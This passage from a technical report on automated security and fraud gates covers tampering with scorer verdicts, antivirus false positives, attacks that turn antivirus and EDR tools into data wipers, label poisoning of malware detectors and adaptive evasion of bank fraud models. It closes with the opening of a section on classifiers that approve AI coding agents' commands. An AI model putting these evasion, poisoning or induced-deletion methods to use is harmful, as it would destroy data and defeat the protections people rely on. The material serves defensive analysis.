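| Getting the scorer to approve a harmful file | **The message passes** |

An intruder who reuses an approval within 30 seconds could do harm by sending the file to someone else or running it as a program, though delivering the same invoice to the same person again may be harmless. The message should therefore also include the recipient, the permitted action, and a number that the enforcement point accepts only once. It should include the file's name too if the name affects which program opens the file.

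The hash check works only if the enforcement point delivers the same copy that it hashed. Otherwise the content can change between check and use, as it can with deletion. The hash check also doesn't close a parsing gap, where the scorer and the recipient read the same bytes differently. The expiry check needs a reliable clock, because an intruder who can set the clock back can reuse expired approvals.

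Many systems authenticate messages with a secret key that both sides share. This is faster than using a signature, but anyone who steals the key from one enforcement point can forge verdicts for every other enforcement point that uses it. With signatures, each enforcement point holds only the public key, which can't be used to forge verdicts. Creating or checking a signature usually takes less than a millisecond on an ordinary server, much less than unpacking and scanning an attachment takes.

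### Intruders with administrator access

None of these measures is reliable against an intruder who has full control of the machine that runs the enforcement point. The intruder can change the enforcement program to ignore verdicts, or bypass it and deliver the file directly. Separate accounts help only if the intruder cannot move from an ordinary account to an administrator's.

Turning limited access to a computer into full control may be getting cheaper. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of an automated search for Linux bugs that used an unreleased model. The search produced 948 working exploits that turn limited access to a standard desktop version of Linux into full control, at an average cost of about $1,279. OpenAI is reporting the bugs to Linux's developers, but the result is a reason not to rely on account permissions alone.

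An organisation can put the scorer and the enforcement point on different machines. An intruder with full control of the scorer can then issue false verdicts, but the enforcement point can still limit deletions per hour. Logs should go to a third machine that accepts new entries but does not let the other two edit old ones. An antivirus program on a laptop cannot be split this way, but it can report regularly to a central server, which raises an alarm if the reports stop or the attested software changes.

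The main burden of attestation is probably maintenance rather than computing time, because the enforcement point does not have to repeat the check for every item. Every legitimate update changes at least one hash, so the operator has to add the new hash to the approved list before the update goes out. Otherwise, the enforcement point will reject healthy scorers, and a fail-closed gate will stop working. The machines also need suitable security hardware. On the smallest devices, even common protections may require too much computing power, according to an earlier survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues.

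### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof could reduce the need to trust the scorer's machine. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model. For each item, the scorer then produces a proof that this exact model computed the reported score from a particular input. The enforcement point can check the proof without repeating the calculation, even if an intruder controls the scorer.

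Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. In 2024, zkLLM, a system for proving the output of language models, reportedly took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). At that speed, one machine could prove roughly 100 verdicts a day. Smaller models need much less computation and newer methods may be faster, but proving every verdict still looks impractical for a busy gate that uses a large model. It is more realistic to prove a random sample of verdicts afterwards, or a rare verdict that triggers an expensive and irreversible action.

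The proof also covers only the calculations written into it. If it covers only the model, an intruder can still alter the unpacker to give the model false features, and the proof will correctly show that the model computed its score from them.

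## How can automatic deletion harm the system it protects?

An antivirus program needs permission to delete almost any file on a computer, because any file might be malware. Even if the program is protected from tampering, it can still delete any of these files when its verdict is wrong or when it applies a correct verdict to the wrong file.

### Two missing certificates

Windows keeps a list of root certificates, which identify the organisations it trusts to vouch for websites and software makers. To check a website's or program's certificate, Windows follows a chain of signatures back to one of these roots. If the root is missing, the check can fail even though the website or program is genuine.

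On 30 April 2026, Microsoft released a Defender antivirus update that added a detection for a trojan (malware disguised as something harmless) called "Cerdigent". The detection matched the Windows settings entries for two genuine root certificates, DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4, according to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware*, an alert from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team. Defender reported a severe infection and removed the certificates from some machines. iTnews (2026) gives the faulty version as 1.449.425.0, while Patch Day Alert's *Cerdigent was a false positive. Check what Defender actually removed* gives 1.449.424.0.

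*Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that some organisations believed the alerts and rebuilt whole systems. According to Underhill, Microsoft had added the detection after attackers obtained software-signing certificates from DigiCert and used some of them to sign malware. DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates in response. The detection was too broad and also flagged DigiCert's root certificates, which were not part of that incident.

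By 4 May, Microsoft had released a corrected Defender update, 1.449.430.0. DigiCert said that day that updating Defender should restore the certificates automatically (Hanspal, 2026, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*). But Notebookcheck reported that administrators who restrict updates had to check the restoration by hand, and that some users still saw the alert on a later version, 1.449.446.0.

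The public record does not show that a learned model made this error. Hanspal called it a mistake in Microsoft's "detection logic", which could mean a rule that a person wrote. The software that removes an item acts on the verdict in the same way whether a model or a hand-written rule produced it.

### Making the gate destroy good data

An attacker can deliberately cause a similar error, called an induced false positive, by provoking a "harmful" verdict on something legitimate so that the gate blocks or deletes it. The attacker does not need permission to delete a file, because the gate already has that permission.

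Working for the security company SafeBreach, Bar and Cohen (2023) showed in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* that automatic deletion can harm the system it protects. Many scanners recognise known malware by a byte signature, a short sequence of bytes found in it. Servers also write text from strangers into their own files, such as visitors' requests in a web server's log or the names people register with in a website's database. If such text contains a signature, a scanner may treat the whole log or database as malware.

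In these tests, Microsoft Defender and Kaspersky's Endpoint Detection and Response, which monitors computers for attacks and responds to them, both deleted legitimate files, including server logs and entire databases. Defender could also delete its own record of detections, which an investigator would need to find out what had happened. Vumetric's *Researchers claim Windows Defender can be fooled into deleting databases* (2024) reported that nobody could undo the deletions from within the security tools.

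The scanners correctly detected the signature, but they wrongly treated the whole of a large file as malicious because of a few bytes from one of its many contributors.

Reports disagree about how much access an attacker needs. Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* says the attacker must first have access to the files or databases. Bar and Cohen say submitting text through an ordinary web form can be enough. The severity rating in Tenable's *Microsoft Defender Denial of Service Vulnerability* (2023) supports Bar and Cohen's account, since it describes a network attack that requires no account and no action by the victim.

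Microsoft's repairs took more than a year and remained incomplete, according to Bar and Cohen (2024), in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*:

| Date | Microsoft's response | What the researchers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | A fix for CVE-2023-24860 that protected several kinds of database and the Windows event log | Delete web-server logs, Defender's own log and databases in an older MySQL format |
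| December 2023 | A fix for CVE-2023-36010 that exempted files resembling the older MySQL format | Delete databases again, and disguise malware so that Defender ignored it |
| Early 2024 | Improved detection, more exemptions and a reminder that customers can choose quarantine by default | Not reported |

The exemption in the second fix was meant to prevent false positives, but it created false negatives because it relied on superficial properties of the file, which malware could copy. Kaspersky released no fix. It said the problem was not a security vulnerability but that it planned some improvements.

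Products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne were not vulnerable to this attack, and Bar and Cohen attribute this to the products' use of machine learning. A few bytes are less likely to change the verdict of a model that uses many features. But this was a test of one technique, and Basciano and colleagues found that planted text can also push learned models towards false positives.

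A hijacked detection update could also make Defender delete system files, as SC Media reported in 2023, although Microsoft had already patched that flaw.

### Deleting the wrong file

An enforcement point can delete the wrong file even when the verdict is correct. This can happen if the product finds malware, notes its path (the file's location, written as a list of folders) and later deletes whatever is at that path. If a user changes where the path leads during the check-to-use gap, the product deletes a different file, possibly one that the user had no permission to delete but the product does.

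SafeBreach (2022) tested 11 security products for this weakness and found six vulnerable. Some products put off a deletion, which lengthened the gap, and then followed the path without checking where it now led. Dark Reading's *For Cyberattackers, Popular EDR Tools Can Turn into Destructive Data Wipers* names the six products:

| Vulnerable product | Fixed version |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender and Defender for Endpoint | Malware Protection Engine 1.1.19700.2 |
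| Trend Micro Apex One | Hotfix 23573 and Patch_b11136 |
| Avast Antivirus and AVG Antivirus | 22.10 |
| SentinelOne | SafeBreach listed no version |

MalwareTips' *Antivirus and EDR solutions tricked into acting as data wipers* reported that all the vendors had released fixes, which would include SentinelOne. The researcher, Or Yair, could make the two Microsoft products delete whole folders but not specific files. According to Exatel's *Zero-Day vulnerabilities found in leading EDR and Antivirus solutions*, the products that resisted the attack came from Palo Alto Networks, Cylance, CrowdStrike, McAfee and Bitdefender.

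Windows can stop untrusted programs from changing files in chosen folders, but this did not help because Windows trusts the antivirus program. Quarantine did not always help either, because an attacker could make the antivirus program delete the quarantine folder.

### Teaching later detectors to condemn harmless software

An attacker can also cause false positives in a detector that has not been trained yet. Many developers label their training files by submitting them to antivirus scanners, often through VirusTotal. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker changes those labels. Dolejš and colleagues had earlier measured the effect of labeling malware as harmless. Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of labeling harmless software as malicious.

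The attack adds a few bytes to copies of a harmless program. These bytes can make a scanner label the copies malicious, but they barely change the broad features that a learned detector uses. If the developer trains the detector on many such copies, it learns that programs with those features are malware and then flags the unaltered original.

In a test on VirusTotal, altering 30 harmless programs raised the average number of scanners that flagged them from zero to 25.9. Developers commonly treat a file as malicious if about ten scanners flag it, so these programs could easily have been mislabeled.

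For the training tests, the researchers used 13 scanners on their own computers and eight kinds of detector. They chose 30 harmless programs and 30 malware samples as targets, added altered copies of all 60 to the training data, and retrained each detector. The table shows how often the detectors then condemned the harmless originals:

| Altered copies per target | Share of all training data | Condemned, with labels from Defender | Condemned, with labels from 13 scanners |
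|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 74.6% | 58.3% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 88.8% | 80.4% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 97.5% | 87.5% |

The study's abstract emphasises a much smaller share, 0.06% per target. That figure is reasonable for an attacker with only one target. A separate test targeted the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus. When copies of that program made up 0.06% of the training data, all eight detectors flagged it as malware. A gate using one of these detectors could delete another security product.

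An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem, because the detectors' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points from 97.43%. Six existing defences against poisoned data gave little protection. With labels from the 13 scanners and 100 copies per target, the attack succeeded on 92.1% of all targets without a defence and on 82.1% with the most effective one.

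The study does not show that anyone has poisoned a commercial detector this way. It added the altered files directly to the training data, whereas a real attacker would depend on a developer collecting them. It also labelled a file malicious if any one of the 13 scanners did, which made false positives more likely. The VirusTotal result is therefore stronger evidence that the labels are vulnerable in practice.

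Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each training file came from, limiting the number of near-identical files, and checking any file whose label suddenly changes. A developer could also keep a collection of important harmless programs and test every new detector on it before release. One wrong verdict on a widely used program should stop the release, even if average accuracy has not changed.

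### What each safeguard would have changed

No single safeguard covers all of these cases:

| Safeguard | DigiCert certificates | Planted signatures | Redirected deletion | Poisoned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine before deletion | The certificates still go missing, but the gate can put them back | The database goes offline but survives | Helps only if the quarantine folder is out of reach | The program stops working until someone releases it |
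| Acting on a held copy or file handle | No effect | No effect | Prevents it | No effect |
| A list of objects never removed automatically | Prevents the removal | Protects the logs and databases on the list | Protects listed files if the gate checks the final target | Protects the programs on the list |
| A cap on actions per hour | Stops the removals after a few machines | Little effect, since one deletion can be enough | Little effect | Limits the number of machines affected |
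| Staged release of updates | Limits the damage to the first group of machines | Little effect, since the signatures were already in use | No effect | Reveals the error if the first group uses the program |
| Tested restoration | Shortens the repair | Recovers the data up to the last backup | Recovers files that are in the backup | Brings the program back |

The gate should store quarantined items where the program that deletes files has no permission to remove them. A separate program can delete them after a fixed period. Storage space also matters, because an attacker could fill the quarantine with large files and force out older ones.

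A file handle is a reference that the operating system gives a program to one open file. It keeps referring to that file even if someone changes where the path leads, so a gate can open a file once, then inspect and quarantine it through the same handle. For mail, the gate can copy the attachment, inspect the copy, and deliver or discard that copy. If the gate has to postpone a deletion, it should record the file's identity and check it again before acting. As with signed verdicts, a hash check helps only if the gate acts on the same file that it hashed.

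A list of objects that are never removed automatically could include root certificates, operating system files, active databases and security logs. Each entry should identify the object reliably, for example by a certificate's hash. Recognising objects by a general format is riskier, as Microsoft's exemption for MySQL files showed. The gate should still scan listed objects and alert a person when it flags one, because an important object can also be infected.

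The list also needs an override, because a rule that prevented anyone from removing a root certificate would be dangerous if the issuer's keys were compromised. In October 2026, Microsoft (2026) published its response to the compromise of keys belonging to eMudhra, a certificate issuer. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that Microsoft had stopped trusting eMudhra. Two people could approve each removal, using signed instructions that name the exact certificate.

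A cap on automatic deletions has to cover the whole organisation. A limit on each machine would not have helped with the DigiCert certificates, because Defender had only two to remove from each one. Suppose a company has 20,000 computers and allows each detection rule to remove 50 items per hour across all of them. An error like the DigiCert one would reach the cap after 25 computers, instead of removing 40,000 certificates. An alarm could then show an engineer that all 50 removals involved the same two certificates.

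An attacker could use decoys to exhaust the cap so that the gate stops removing real malware. At the cap, the gate should therefore stop only removals and still prevent flagged programs from running. It can also keep a separate count for each rule, so that decoys for one rule do not stop removals under the others.

A backup is useful only if it can still be restored after the gate has acted. iTnews described a related failure in April 2026, when Microsoft blocked a driver (a program that connects software to hardware or the operating system) that several backup products used. The driver had a serious vulnerability, so blocking it was defensible, but some users could no longer open their backups or had trouble restoring from them. An operator can test for this by having the gate remove a harmless test object and then restoring it, and should repeat the test after major updates. The restoration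 must not depend on the removed object. For instance, if a machine needs a deleted certificate to verify updates, it cannot install an update that restores the certificate.

### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection data to Windows computers running its security program, the Falcon sensor, and many of them crashed. Although the update deleted nothing, it is the clearest example of why updates should be released in stages.

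CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection that was defined with 21 input fields, although the sensor supplied only 20 values. Earlier detections accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the new detections required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. A checking program had approved the data because it was also designed for 21 values. As with Cloudflare's feature file, the fault was in data that the company distributed automatically.

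The data contained hand-written patterns, which CrowdStrike says are separate from its machine-learning models. The models were part of the sensor software, which the company released first to its own computers, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

CrowdStrike did not release the detection data in stages, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Customers who had chosen an older sensor version could still receive the faulty data immediately if that version was 7.11 or later. CrowdStrike withdrew the data after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online.

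CrowdStrike has since begun releasing updates to its detection data in stages, first to a small group of computers and then to progressively larger ones. Between stages, the company waits and checks for crashes, slow performance or a sudden rise in detections, and it withdraws the update if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to install these updates.

The same monitoring could have caught the Cerdigent error, because computer after computer in the first group would have reported the same "trojan" in the same two certificates. But staged release misses faults that the first group does not trigger. That group needs to run a variety of software, or it may not include the one program that a poisoned detector flags as malicious. Staged release also does not help when a fault appears everywhere on a particular date, as in the Exchange Server failure.

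### When waiting costs more

CrowdStrike had skipped staged rollout so that it could respond quickly to new threats, and delay does leave computers unprotected against those threats for longer. In an invented example, a company updates a million computers by sending each update to 1% of them, waiting two hours and then sending it to the rest. One update in 1,000 is faulty and damages every computer it reaches, but the fault always shows within two hours.

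Without stages, each update damages an average of 1,000 computers (a million divided by 1,000). With stages, the average is 10, which is 990 fewer. However, staging leaves 99% of the computers without the new detection for two hours. If the malware would otherwise infect 100 of the million computers per hour, the delay allows 198 more infections, so waiting is better. At 10,000 infections per hour, it allows 19,800, so immediate release is better. The two options do equal harm at 500 infections per hour, assuming that an infection and a faulty update are equally harmful.

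Neither of the real updates seems to have been very urgent. CrowdStrike's was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques. In the DigiCert case, iTnews quoted the security researcher Florian Roth, who pointed out that DigiCert had revoked the last of the misused certificates on 17 April, more than ten days before the faulty Defender update. A few more hours of testing would have added little to that delay.

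When malware spreads quickly, stopping it from running is urgent, but deleting its file can usually wait. The company could send an emergency update that immediately lets every computer block new programs, then grant permission to delete in stages. Objects on the never-remove list would only trigger an alert.

Even an emergency update should run on a few test machines first. CrowdStrike's faulty data would have crashed Windows even if the sensor had not been allowed to delete anything. The crash occurred the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of routine notification, so a short test on computers with normal activity would probably have revealed it.

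## What is different when payments are screened?

A system that screens payments has much less time than a malware scanner, because someone is waiting at a till or on a checkout page. Blocking a legitimate payment and approving a fraudulent one both cost money, so a bank can calculate the best threshold. The law also limits how long the bank may hold a payment and how it may treat customers it turns away.

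### From the till to the bank and back

When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal sends the details to the acquirer, a bank or other company that processes payments for the shop. The acquirer sends an authorisation request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that issued the card. The issuer approves or declines the request "within seconds", according to Visa (2026), and the reply travels back the same way.

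An online shop can score an order for fraud before asking for payment, and the issuer can score the payment request when it arrives, while also checking the balance and spending limits. The model has only part of the few seconds available, because the other checks and the network take time too.

A single payment contains little information, so most of the evidence comes from comparing it with earlier ones. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) uses features including the number of payments in the past hour, the average amount over 30 days, and whether the recipient is new. A bank can update many of these figures between payments, so the model only has to look them up. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that combines a learned model with hand-written rules and lets a payment through only if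 both accept it.

### Stand-in authorisation

If the issuer's system doesn't respond, the card network or another processor can respond in its place, which is called stand-in processing. Every issuer on Visa's network has this backup, and it takes milliseconds, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*.

When a card issuer doesn't answer a payment request by the deadline, a stand-in system answers for it. The issuer decides in advance what the stand-in may approve. *Stand-in Processing*, documentation from the card processor Paymentology, describes two versions. The basic version declines every unanswered payment, so it fails closed. The enhanced version approves payments that meet the issuer's criteria and declines the rest, so it fails open within limits.

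An issuer's limits for outages should cover a card's total spending as well as each payment, and Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* provide for cumulative limits. Suppose an issuer allows €50 per payment and €150 per card during an outage. A thief with 200 stolen cards can then take at most €30,000, however long the outage lasts. With only the €50 limit, the thief could keep using every card until the issuer's system came back.

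Strict limits also turn away genuine customers. Visa's *Smarter STIP* reports that stand-in processing under fixed rules approves 67% of payments, compared with 93% when issuers make the decision themselves. During an eight-hour outage at a large Canadian processor in February 2019, stand-in processing declined all 600,000 payments.

In October 2020, Visa introduced a neural network that predicts what an issuer would have decided during an outage. The network learned from billions of payments over six months, nearly all from times when issuers were available, because outages provide too few examples and no reliable labels. Most declines have causes other than fraud, such as a low balance or a limit on card activity, so the network is not a fraud detector.

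Visa says the network agrees with issuers more than 95% of the time, but if issuers approve 93% of payments, a rule that approved everything would agree with them 93% of the time. The share of issuers' declines that the network reproduces would be more useful, but Visa does not give it. During one European bank's outage, the network raised approvals by more than 30% for online and other remote payments, but Visa does not say how many of the extra payments were fraudulent. The issuer's cumulative limit should therefore stay in force even when a learned model makes the stand-in decisions.

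### When is it worth blocking a payment?

Suppose a payment has a probability *p* of being fraudulent. If the bank blocks a genuine payment, the mistake costs *C*_false, which includes the lost sale and the time spent helping the customer. If it approves a fraudulent one, the mistake costs *C*_miss. The comparison is the same as between failing open and failing closed, but *p* now describes a single payment instead of all traffic. Blocking is cheaper when *p* × *C*_miss (the expected cost of approving) is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*_false (the expected cost of blocking). Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p* × (*C*_false + *C*_miss) > *C*_false, so the bank should block when:

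*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If a wrong block costs 20 and a missed fraud costs 500, blocking a payment is cheaper on average when the probability of fraud is above 20/520, or about 3.8%. At 5%, approving costs 25 on average and blocking costs 19. At 3%, approving costs 15 and blocking costs 19.40. Just above the threshold, about 96 of every 100 payments are genuine, but blocking all 100 is still cheaper than approving them.

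The threshold probability of fraud for blocking a payment should fall as the amount rises, because the amount usually makes up most of the cost of a missed fraud. If a wrong block costs 20, the threshold is 67% when a miss would cost 10, and 0.4% when it would cost 5,000.

The rule works only if the score is a true probability, so that about 4% of payments scored at 4% turn out to be fraudulent. Many models don't meet this condition. In one set of card payments used in *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), only 0.17% were fraudulent, but researchers often train models on data in which half are. A model trained this way gives scores that are far too high for real payments.

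To correct a score, the bank can convert it to odds (the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud) and multiply those odds by the odds of fraud in real traffic, here 0.17/99.83. A score of 50% then becomes a probability of 0.17%. The raw score has to reach about 96% before the corrected probability passes 3.8%. A bank that applied the 3.8% threshold to the raw scores would block far too many genuine payments.

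The formula also treats each payment separately. A customer whose card fails twice in a week may start using another bank's card, so the second wrong block can cost much more than the first. An approved fraud shows the thief what gets through, so a miss can lead to more fraud. The probabilities come from past fraud, which may differ from next month's. The bank rarely learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent.

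### Fraudsters who adapt

Carminati and colleagues tested how well thieves could adapt to six fraud detectors. They took about one million real transactions from a banking group, removed the known fraud, and added artificial fraud. Their attacker had stolen access to customers' online banking and could see a month of each victim's transactions. The attacker trained a substitute detector on older data and submitted only payments the substitute accepted. The real detector flagged the 1% of payments that looked most suspicious, roughly as many as the bank's staff could inspect.

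The table shows results for an attacker who knew nothing about the real detector. "Victims noticed" is the share of victims for whom the detector flagged the attack.

| Detector | 20 payments of €2,500: payments missed | Victims noticed | 5 payments of €15,000: payments missed | Victims noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% |
| Neural network | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% |
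| XGBoost | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% |
| Model trained with analysts' feedback | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% |
| The bank's own system | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

Some of these detectors were weak even before the attacker adapted. The bank's own system found only 11.5% of the ordinary artificial fraud, and logistic regression found 46.2%. The random forest better shows the effect of adaptation, because it found 96.2% of ordinary fraud but missed more than 60% of the adapted payments. It still flagged at least one payment for most victims, since an attacker who makes several payments has to avoid detection every time. If the bank freezes the account at the first flagged payment, the attacker may get much less than the share of missed payments suggests.

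More knowledge didn't always help the attacker. An attacker with the bank's own training data got between 45% and 99% of the €2,500 payments past the detectors. An attacker with an exact copy of the detector could test each payment before submitting it, so every submitted payment passed. The study's abstract gives a range of 60% to 100%, which leaves out its lowest results.

A thief with a stolen card number usually can't see the owner's past payments. Lunghi and colleagues studied an attacker of this kind, who also had no access to the model's weights. The attacker used reinforcement learning, a method that learns by trial and error. A program chose details such as the amount, submitted the payment, and used the approval or refusal to improve the next choice. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

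| Data | Detector | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, card and terminal history unknown | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Simulated payments, card and terminal history unknown | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Real card payments, 25% of features fixed and 50% unknown | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Real card payments, 25% of features fixed and 50% unknown | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% |

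In the simulated payments, the two detectors found ordinary fraud almost equally well, with a recall of 82% for the random forest and 81% for the neural network. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that one was much easier to fool.

The percentages probably overstate the danger to a real bank. Half the payments in the data were fraudulent, and the detector was simplified and did not change during the attack. The attacker would also need many cards. If each refusal gets a card blocked, 300 attempts with a 24% success rate would use up about 228 cards. A bank can make the attack harder by linking related attempts, such as those using many cards from one device, and limiting the total for the whole group.

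Success also depends on which parts of a payment record the attacker can change. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network with three methods. The first ignored the rules for valid records, and the researchers then discarded impossible results, such as a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. The second repaired the record after each change. The third also changed only fields that a real attacker might control. These are the average numbers of valid records for which the verdict changed:

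| Data | Records tested (approximate) | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired during the attack | Repaired, with only the attacker's fields changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 26,800 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 11,800 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 25,900 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A tester who used only the first method would have concluded that the loan model was almost immune to attack. Loan applicants supply much of the information that model relies on, such as the amount and length of the loan. Leaving the other fields alone helped the attacker, because every altered record was then valid. For online payments, most of the useful evidence was in fields the payer could not edit. The counts include changes from "genuine" to "fraud" as well as from "fraud" to "genuine", so they don't measure how often thieves would succeed.

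These results support basing a fraud score mainly on the history of the card and the shop, which a thief can't easily rewrite. Training on altered records also helped. Zeng and colleagues measured how well each model ranked fraud above genuine payments under attack, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For online payments, this training raised the result from 0.412 to 0.453. Clipping unusually large or small values before scoring, a simpler defence, lowered it to 0.367.

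### Holding a payment

A bank that is unsure about a payment can abstain by holding it while someone investigates. Holding a payment works poorly at a till, but a bank transfer can often wait, and an online shop can review an order before sending the goods. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that decides which orders to pass and which to send to investigators. The business can cap either the number of investigations or the loss from fraud.

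The cost rule can include this third option. Suppose a hold costs 4 in staff time and inconvenience, and the review always reaches the right answer. Approving is cheaper than holding when *p* × 500 is less than 4, which means *p* is below 0.8%. Blocking is cheaper than holding when (1 − *p*) × 20 is less than 4, which means *p* is above 80%. The bank should hold every payment in between.

If the reviewers release one fraudulent payment in five, a hold costs 4 + 0.2 × *p* × 500, and the range becomes much narrower:

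| Quality of the review | Approve | Hold | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Below 0.8% | 0.8% to 80% | Above 80% |
| Misses one fraud in five | Below 1% | 1% to 13% | Above 13% |

Even this range may contain more payments than the staff can check. If it does, the bank has to hold only the payments for which a review saves the most money, and use the 3.8% threshold for the rest.

In the UK, a bank normally has to deliver a transfer by the end of the next business day after receiving the order. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024, let it wait until the end of the fourth business day if, by the normal deadline, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank may use the extra time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police, and decide whether to pay. The rule covers sterling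 transfers within the UK that the payer orders, so it does not apply to card payments.

The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it, and what the customer can do to help. It must also cover any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay. A 1% chance of fraud may justify a hold on cost grounds, but it probably doesn't meet the legal test. The gate therefore needs to record the specific reasons for suspicion as well as the score.

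### Sanctions screening at Starling Bank

Banks also screen customers and payments against sanctions lists, which name people and organisations whose money they must freeze or whom they must not deal with. The software mostly matches names, allowing for different spellings, but also compares details such as nationality. Its score measures how similar two records are, not how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. The cost rule does not apply either, since a bank must not accept a sanctioned customer even if the expected loss is small.

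Starling, a British bank that operates through a phone app, had a serious fault in this screening for more than five years. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, fined it almost £29 million in September 2024, partly for this fault and partly for opening accounts for high-risk customers despite a restriction. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a setup error meant that from 20 July 2017 the system compared customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the sanctions list, those who were UK citizens or residents. At least one sanctioned person opened an account during the period the FCA investigated. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings.

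During a full review of sanctions screening, Starling's compliance staff noticed on 30 January 2023 that the system had produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers since 1 July 2022. The bank corrected the settings and screened its 3.5 million active customers again, which produced about 48,000 alerts for staff to review.

The FCA had already warned Starling in writing in March 2021 that the bank was screening customers only against sanctioned people known to live in the UK or have links to it, although the bank's own policy was broader. Starling had accepted the risk that a sanctioned person might move to the UK without the authorities knowing. The notice does not explain why the bank treated the narrow screening as an acceptable risk in 2021 and as a configuration fault in 2023.

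A single canary item could have exposed the problem years earlier. A tester who picked a name at random from the full list would have had an almost 99% chance (3,049 in 3,088) of choosing one that the system ignored. But a tester who chose someone living in London would have seen a correct alert and might have concluded that everything worked. An even simpler check, comparing the number of names in use with the number on the official list, could have run automatically after every update.

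Starling had no formal method for testing the screening and no reports on the number of alerts. The alerts stopped in July 2022 at the latest, and an alarm for long periods without alerts would have caught this. The system also screened customers only every 14 days, and only after they had opened an account. Starling later switched to daily screening and began tracking alerts.

Screening that works correctly can produce many alerts. When Starling rescreened 3,988,143 past payments, it got 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. If a bank automatically blocked every payment with an alert, it would disrupt a large share of its business, so banks need enough staff to review possible matches quickly.

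### The right to contest a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A single refused purchase probably does not have a significant enough effect to qualify, but a closed account or a refused loan might.

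In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman whose loan application the bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The case was about creditworthiness, but a company that sells fraud scores could be in the same position if banks follow its scores almost automatically. A nominal human approval at the bank would not necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

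The UK has since replaced its version of the EU rule, Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant automated decisions more widely, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

A customer who contests a decision also needs to know how the company reached it. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU court held that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them only a complex formula is not enough. A full list of a fraud detector's thresholds would help thieves, but a bank can often explain that a payment was unusually large and went to a new recipient. Whoever reviews the complaint needs the features and score from the time of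 the decision, and the authority to reverse it.

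## How well do classifiers approve the commands of AI coding agents?

The same command from an AI agent can be right in one session and destructive in another. This makes approving commands a different problem from detecting fraud, where a model compares a payment with earlier ones. If a developer asks a coding agent to delete an old branch (a separate line of work in a software project), the agent is right to delete that branch but wrong to delete a colleague's branch with a similar name, although the two commands look almost identical.

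Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might still allow some risky actions, for example when the user's intention is ambiguous. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August. By November, according to Anthropic, it was the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

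### Which actions reach the classifier

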